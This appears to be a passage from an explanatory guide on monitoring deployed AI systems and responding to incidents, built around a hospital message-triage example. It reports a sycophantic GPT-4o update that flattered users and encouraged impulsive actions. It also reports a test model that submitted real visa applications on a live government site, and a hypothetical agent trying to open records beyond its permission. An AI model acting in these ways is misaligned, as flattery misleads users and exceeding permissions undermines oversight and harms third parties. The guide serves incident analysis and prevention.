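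Sequential methods have begun to appear in work on language systems. *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential tests to the programs that check AI agents' work. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) covers a system that reuses stored answers to customers' questions, and compares two ways to detect a change in how often a stored answer would be correct. One method tested successive blocks of data. The other was the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM that processed one case at a time. Both raised an alarm in the fifth of eight blocks of one company's messages, but neither raised an alarm on another company's messages. Both methods needed labels showing which stored answers were correct.

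### Estimating accuracy without labels

If the assistant's scores are well calibrated, the hospital can estimate sensitivity without asking anyone to judge a message. The scores in each pile add up to the number of urgent messages expected there, so

estimated sensitivity = sum of scores in the urgent pile ÷ sum of all scores.

In the earlier calibration example, the average score was 30% in the urgent pile and 0.1% in the routine pile. The estimated sensitivity is therefore (974 × 0.30) ÷ (974 × 0.30 + 9,026 × 0.001), or about 97%. The true sensitivity is 95%, so an apparently small calibration error inflates the estimate by about two percentage points.

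The method also assumes that the scores stay calibrated when the messages change. After the drug recall, the assistant would give questions about the drug the same low scores as before, so the estimate would stay at 97% no matter how many urgent messages the assistant missed.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a method that uses disagreement between models and aims to raise an alarm only when changes in the data are likely to hurt performance. It worked on synthetic, image and healthcare data, but its success in detecting real declines varied between runs, and its guarantees hold only under certain assumptions. The hospital would still need nurses to read messages, but it could use such a method to decide which ones they should read first.

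### Twenty checks a day

A check at the 5% level raises a false alarm on one day in 20. If the hospital runs 20 independent checks, the share of days with at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

That is about 19 days a month, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Every remedy makes real declines harder or slower to detect.

| Remedy | Days with a false alarm | Cost |
|---|---|---|
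| None | 64% | None in delay |
| Run each check at the 0.25% level | 5% | The 70/130 sample needs 46 days instead of 23 to detect the fall to 90% |
| Act only if the same check fails two days running | 5% | If a real decline fails the check on half of all days, the average wait rises from two days to six |

The second row uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of checks. A less strict method controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. The analyst ranks the day's p-values (the probabilities of results at least this extreme by chance) from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with 0.25%, 0.5%, 0.75% and so on. The check with the largest p-value within its limit raises an alarm, as do all checks with smaller p-values. Three checks with p-values of 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.7% would all raise alarms, while Bonferroni would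 flag only the first. The less strict method suits the hospital because a real fault is likely to affect several metrics at once.

Dolin and colleagues recommend versions of this method designed for continuous monitoring. *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (2012) adapts the method to many CUSUM charts running at once, such as one for each hospital in a network.

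*KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models for fairness between groups, shows how a higher alarm limit reduces false alarms but delays detection. Its developers introduced a shift into 48 simulated monitoring runs across 16 diseases. A CUSUM alarm set at four standard deviations detected the shift in 41 runs, after an average of 1.46 time windows, but raised 59 false alarms. At eight standard deviations, it raised only 11 false alarms, but it detected 38 shifts and took an average of 2.87 windows. These averages exclude missed shifts, so the added delay understates how much the higher limit weakens detection.

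The hospital can also reduce false alarms by letting fewer checks interrupt people. A change in message length can wait for the weekly review, but a missed emergency justifies an alert without a statistical test.

### Monitoring the drafted replies

Dolin and colleagues' framework does not yet cover generative models, such as the one that drafts the replies. The hospital can still combine several imperfect signals.

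**A fixed test set** shows whether the system has changed. The provider could have the assistant answer the same 200 messages every night. Since the messages stay the same, a lasting change in the results must come from the assistant or from the way people or software score it. The provider has to run the test for a few weeks to learn how much the results normally vary. If six replies are usually unsafe and 14 are unsafe one night, someone should investigate the next morning. A fixed set can't reveal a problem with a new drug that none of its messages mention, so the provider should test new subjects with a separate set and keep the old one for comparison.

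**Silent model changes** can occur even when the hospital pays for a fixed version. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that companies hosting language models may alter the software, hardware or model behind the same version name. The researchers sent one token (a word or part of a word) and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens, which let them detect a change as small as a single step of extra training. But only 23% of the endpoints (connections to hosted models) they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, supplied these probabilities.

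*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that detects changes to a model using only its visible output. The method finds prompts for which different next tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can shift how often it produces each one. The researchers tested it on 131 endpoints and reported that it cost one-thirtieth as much as comparable methods. The method can detect that a model has changed but not whether its replies are worse, so the provider should run the full test set after an alarm.

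**Automated judges** can score every live reply, so small changes show up quickly. With the judge described earlier, a rise in unsafe replies from 3.5% to 4.5% would raise the flagged share from 8.0% to 8.8%. At 10,000 replies a day, the hospital could detect that increase within a day or two. But a fall of one percentage point in the judge's specificity would raise the flagged share by about as much, so the hospital should also rerun the judge every day on replies nurses have already labelled.

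**User feedback** depends on who responds. Suppose 5% of patients are unhappy with a reply, and 20% of them respond to a survey, compared with 2% of satisfied patients. Complaints would make up 34% of responses. If a more visible survey button raised the response rate of satisfied patients to 5%, complaints would fall to 17% even if the replies were no better. Rao and colleagues also cite research showing that people may not report problems if reporting is a burden or they don't know they can. A patient whose message was sorted into the wrong category may not know that anything went wrong.

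**Nurses' corrections** are just as ambiguous. In the British X-ray trial, Luis and colleagues also had four readers at each site accept or reject the AI's results over ten sessions. At one site, the odds of acceptance rose by about 8% per session. Without correct diagnoses to compare against, the researchers could not tell whether the readers had learned when to trust the AI or had stopped checking it carefully. If nurses begin to change fewer drafts, the hospital should have other nurses review a sample of the unchanged ones.

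### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known field case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. In 63% of comparisons between a patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model gave the higher score to the patient who developed it, whereas Epic had reported 76% to 83%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Guessing would give 50%. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis.

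The researchers attributed the gap mainly to definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after clinicians had acted. None of this is evidence of drift, and the model may have been equally weak on its first day in Michigan. If it was, a chart comparing each month with the first would have shown a stable line.

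*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared a sepsis model's alerts in the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, to 1,363 a day, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Counting alerts revealed the burden on staff, but hospitals would have had to check diagnoses to learn whether the model had become worse.

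In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The second version scored between 82% and 92% on the measure for which the first had scored 63% in Michigan, and it outperformed the first at every site.

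False alarms remained a problem. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could miss many more patients or raise many more alerts than it expected. The researchers advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

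## Acting on an alert and reporting incidents

Suppose the hospital's urgent pile falls to 800 messages on Wednesday 13 January, below the control chart's lower limit of 884. The provider replaced prompt 13 with prompt 14 the day before, but nobody at the hospital has connected the two events. The hospital has to start acting before it knows whether the assistant is missing more urgent messages or only raising fewer false alarms.

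### From alert to closure

| Step | Options | What favours each |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the measurement | Check first, or act at once | Checking avoids a response to a broken counter. A single severe event, such as missed chest pain, needs no statistics |
| 2. Limit the harm | Add human checks, restrict the system, or switch it off | Depends on how well people can cope without the system |
| 3. Find the cause | Work back through recent changes, or look for a pattern in the failures | The first is quick if the fault began on a known date. The second is necessary if the software didn't change, as after a drug recall |
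| 4. Correct or roll back | Patch the current version, or return to an earlier one | A patch is fast but untested. The earlier version has test results, but its model may no longer be available |
| 5. Measure again | Fixed tests only, or live data too | Fixed tests give an answer within hours. Live data take longer but include today's patients |
| 6. Report | At once, or when the cause is known | An early report lets others protect themselves. A later one is more accurate |
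| 7. Revise the metric | Add a test for this fault, or change the metric | Adding a test keeps old results comparable. A metric that could not have revealed the fault has to change, and then needs a new baseline |

The steps overlap. Legal deadlines for reporting serious incidents can start when an organisation becomes aware of the harm, so a first report may be due during step 2. Some organisations borrow their sequence from cybersecurity. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, for example, has five phases: preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and post-incident activity. Eradication fits a security intrusion better than an incident caused by a drug recall, where the correct answers have changed and there is nothing to remove.

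To confirm the alarm, the hospital first checks that 10,000 messages arrived as usual and that the logs are complete. Four nurses then spend about two hours reading 500 of the 1,000 borderline messages in the routine pile. They would normally find three or four urgent ones. If the assistant's misses had tripled from 10 to 30 a day, they would find ten or eleven. Treating eight or more as confirmation would raise a false alarm about 3% of the time and detect the tripling about 82% of the time. Waiting two hours would mean about two extra missed messages, which is acceptable unless the misses include emergencies.

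### When to switch a system off before the cause is known

Switching the assistant off helps only if the hospital has a better replacement. Suppose the nurses find that the assistant now misses 30 of the 200 urgent messages that arrive each day. The hospital can free up 100 hours of nurses' time, enough to read 6,000 messages at one a minute.

| Option | Urgent messages nobody reads that day |
|---|---|
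| Assistant on; nurses read only the urgent pile | 30 |
| Assistant off; nurses read 6,000 messages in order of arrival | 80 |
| Assistant on; nurses read the urgent pile and 5,200 routine messages, highest scores first | About 4 |

The last figure assumes that 70% of the misses are still among the borderline messages. If the scores had become no better than chance at finding misses, about 13 urgent messages would go unread, which is still far fewer than with the assistant off.

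By contrast, if a drafted reply recommends a dangerous dose, the hospital should switch off drafting immediately, because nurses can write replies themselves and the only drawback is that this takes longer. It generally makes sense to switch a system off before the cause is known when the fallback would do less harm than the faulty system, or when nobody can put a limit on the damage.

Agents often meet the second condition because their actions can reach systems outside the organisation. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, recommends building ways to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly after an incident or a near miss. It also advises organisations to set severity criteria beforehand, practise with drills, and verify and strengthen an agent's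 containment before letting it resume. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but others, such as hospitals, can also decide in advance which events would justify a shutdown.

Staff should save the logs and an exact copy of the faulty configuration before anyone changes the assistant, or they may be unable to reproduce the fault. If a comparison of the two prompts shows that prompt 13 catches the missing messages, the provider restores that prompt.

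The hospital also has to find the patients already affected. At 20 extra misses a day, a fault that lasted three days would leave about 60 more urgent messages in the routine pile. The provider can sort those days' messages again with prompt 13, and nurses can read every message that moves to the urgent pile. There would be at least 520 of these, which would take nine hours to read.

An alarm may stop even if the correction failed, because an unusually bad day tends to be followed by a better one. The hospital should decide in advance how many new messages it needs to close the incident, and compare them with the original baseline.

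### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users excessively. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

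Evaluations before release, including those of the model's behaviour, had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, and users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

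The A/B test was a poor safeguard because OpenAI's A/B tests use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training signal based on the same kind of ratings. A model that learned to please users would therefore tend to do well on both. OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

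Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, which gave it time to make a slower correction based on better evidence. On Monday it began rolling the model back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to letting problems with deception, reliability or personality block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It planned an optional trial phase for some releases and clearer notices of small updates.

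Giving expert testers more influence carries a risk, because a veto based on feeling alone could block good updates. In its account, OpenAI does not report how often testers have felt that something was off when nothing was wrong. A warning could instead trigger a specific test before launch. If a nurse finds the assistant's new drafts "pushy", the hospital can define "pushy" and have other nurses rate 200 drafts from each version without knowing which version produced them.

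### Three faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | What happened | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Fix deployed from 4 September |
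| Output corruption | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters, or obvious errors in code, sometimes appeared in answers | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | The software that picks each next token sometimes dropped the most probable one | Rolled back on 4 and 12 September |

The routing error first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic does not give similar figures for the other two faults.

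The percentages differ so much partly because one counts requests and the other counts users. If every message had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a user who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one error. But a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had a much worse experience than any average would show.

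Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A fault that affects few requests is hard to detect in an average score. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 60% on the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to that server, the average falls by 0.16 percentage points. An evaluator would need about 490,000 questions to detect that fall, by the sample-size formula for comparison with a fixed threshold. If 16% of requests go there, about 1,200 questions would be enough. A test that bypasses the routing would never detect the fault.

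Diagnosis was hard for other reasons too. The faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports seemed contradictory. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change. Listing every change, however routine, next to the chart of complaints would have made the link easier to spot.

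Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. It added a release test for unexpected characters and began building tools to investigate feedback without sacrificing privacy. It also rolled back the change suspected of triggering a compiler fault on Sonnet 4, although it had not reproduced the fault there.

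Anthropic changed the incident's status to "monitoring" on 12 September and "resolved" on 17 September in its public log, *Model output quality* (2025). It was still rolling out the routing fix on Amazon Bedrock when it published the postmortem, so a hospital that used Claude through Bedrock should have kept its own incident open.

### The same problem in Claude Code

Users complained again in spring 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes in products built around the models. The changes did not affect Anthropic's programming interface (API), which gives direct access to the models, so a test run through the API could not have revealed these faults.

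The first change, on 4 March, lowered the default amount of reasoning from "high" to "medium" to reduce delays. Internal tests had found only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, but users noticed and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to clear Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn too, which Anthropic said made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to write less. Combined with other prompt changes, it made Claude's code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

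Anthropic's internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different builds from the public, that the memory bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and that the evaluations were too narrow to detect a 3% fall in quality from the prompt changes. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public version, run broader evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and release changes gradually.

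An outside user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching code before editing it towards editing straight away. Anthropic's postmortem does not verify all her claims, but her method is another way to detect a decline, because session records can show a clear change in how a system works even when the share of tasks it completes changes little. The hospital could track how often the assistant opens a patient's record before it sorts a message.

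### When a change makes old evidence void

A test result applies to a particular system, group of cases and scoring method. Changing any of these can invalidate that result, but rarely invalidates all results.

| Change | Old evidence that no longer holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Nearly all results for the assistant | The full release test, all fixed tests, validation of the automated judge on the new replies, and the live baseline |
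| New prompt | Sensitivity, specificity and safety of replies, until a comparison shows no important difference | Fixed tests with both prompts, including typing errors and repeated tries; then a gradual release |
| New cut-off for "urgent" | Sensitivity and specificity at the old cut-off | Recalculate both from the saved scores and labels |
| New server, hardware or routing | The assumption that live answers match tested ones | Fixed tests through the same route as patients' messages |
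| New drug list or record search | Results for messages that use it | Tests on those messages and a random sample of others |
| New clinic or language | Any claim that covers the new patients | A labelled sample from those patients |
| New judge or rating guide | Comparisons with earlier scores | Old and new methods on the same cases |

A provider that changes its prompt every two weeks could not repeat the full release test after every change, because version 2's test took 3,500 urgent messages. Requiring the full test each time might also lead the provider to put off useful corrections. But the Claude cases are good evidence against exempting changes that seem minor, because a traffic setting and an instruction to write less both harmed quality.

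Testing the old and new prompts on the same messages is a workable compromise. Suppose 4% of all urgent messages are caught only by prompt 13 and 1% only by prompt 14, so the share caught falls by three percentage points with the new prompt. A paired test with about 430 urgent messages would have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Those messages need to include short ones, ones written in a second language and follow-ups to old conversations, because even a large test can leave out the situation in which the fault occurs.

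Small losses can also accumulate. If each of five new prompts lowers sensitivity by one point, each may pass a comparison with the previous prompt even though sensitivity falls from 96% to 91% overall. The provider should also compare each prompt with the version that passed the full release test. When it releases several changes together, it should test the combination, because each of OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial on its own.

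### What counts as an incident

Incident reports can reveal failures that no metric covers, but organisations define incidents differently. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the definitions used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

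According to Garris, in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, the draft international standard ISO/IEC 25870 defines an AI incident as an event that "results or can result in harm", and specifies in a note that this includes near misses. NIST, NSA and CISA define a narrower *control incident*, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight.

| Event | OECD | Draft ISO/IEC 25870 | US control incident | "Serious incident" in the EU AI Act |
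|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant sorts a chest-pain message as routine, but a nurse finds it in time | Hazard | Incident | No | No |
| Nobody finds the message, and the patient suffers lasting heart damage | Incident | Incident | No | Yes, unless medical device rules apply instead |
| A later version tries, without instruction, to open records outside its permission, and a safeguard blocks it | Probably a hazard | Incident, if harm could have followed | Near miss | No |

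A hospital that reported 40 incidents under the ISO/IEC draft might have had only two under the OECD definition, so totals are comparable only when they use the same definition. Near misses are worth recording because they are more common than injuries and can reveal the same fault earlier.

### What a report records

The OECD framework has 29 fields, chosen from 88 candidates in four existing systems. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The optional fields include the date, the country, the organisations involved, the number of people affected, the system's autonomy and the steps to reproduce the incident.

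Keeping most fields optional lets a patient file a report without knowing which model a hospital uses. But the name and version of the system are also optional, and without them an investigator can't tell whether ten reports concern the same fault. The hospital has this information in its logs and should always include it in its reports.

ISO/IEC 25870 turns the framework into a standard. In May 2026 it was a working draft with 36 fields in five categories and a target date of October 2027. Garris, the project's editor, says it will not cover when to report an incident, who must report it, or who should receive the report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists these among the choices that designers of any reporting system must make, along with whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens after a report arrives.

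### Why counts from news are not rates

Two public collections cover many kinds of AI incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draws on news media. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and people review the submissions. The database held 6,173 reports by May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*).

The number of reports may rise because AI systems cause harm more often, because more people use them, or because journalists pay more attention. Suppose the assistant's provider receives 20 reports of missed messages when ten hospitals use it, and 50 when 40 hospitals do. The total has more than doubled, but reports per hospital have fallen from 2 to 1.25. That rate may have fallen only because some staff have stopped reporting.

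*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harm from *exposure*, the opportunity for harm to occur. Its main example is US users who seek support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. It counts a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
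| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harmful share of those conversations | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

News-based counts suggested that the product was rapidly getting worse, but the estimated risk per conversation fell. Many of the OECD entries were duplicates or general articles. After removing them, the researchers found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

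The estimates are rough. They apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. The 60% and 33% shares of harmful responses come from conversations that OpenAI considered challenging, so they are probably too high for ordinary ones. After accounting for uncertainty, the researchers' model gave a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both worsened. The remaining 32% was too uncertain to classify.

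Harm increased even though the rate fell, because an estimated 1.6 million more conversations went badly in 2025. A developer needs the rate to judge whether its safeguards are improving, and a health service needs the total to plan for how many people may need help.

McGregor argues that incident counts need a denominator, using the example of self-driving cars, whose safety people can judge per mile travelled. Most AI products have no public equivalent of miles. The OECD's field for breadth of deployment offers choices from "pilot project" to "widespread deployment", which are too coarse to calculate a rate. The hospital, however, knows how many messages the assistant sorts, and it should include that number and the dates in every incident summary it shares.

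Incident reporting may be slow to improve. Companies need records of accidents to improve their products, but McGregor points out that product liability makes collecting those records politically difficult. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU AI Act does not require authorities to combine or publish the reports they receive.

### The gaps named at NIST's workshop

NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. Its findings are in Internal Report 8621, which NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced in November. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It identifies these areas for future work:

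- updating NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, including SP 800-61
- new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents
- monitoring and the collection of evidence
- sharing information about incidents
- clarifying how developers, deployers and users coordinate and who is responsible for what

SP 800-61 is for cybersecurity incidents (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*). An assistant that misses urgent messages after a prompt change hasn't been hacked, so the hospital's security team may have no procedure for it. NIST's *AI Incident Management* slides describe plans for a second set of recommendations on misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety. A slow loss of sensitivity in one hospital could fall outside that focus too.

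Information sharing and incident reporting also need separate arrangements. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority. The provider could warn its other hospitals about prompt 14 within an hour, long before anyone knew whether the fault required a formal report.

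US reporting rules for AI developers began to change in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website. The model was supposed to use a practice form, which had failed to load. A White House task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing the process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

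That process is for AI developers, so the hospital still has to set its own reporting lines by contract. The contract should name someone at each organisation who can respond at any hour, and require the provider to warn every affected customer as soon as it confirms a fault, even if it doesn't yet know the cause.
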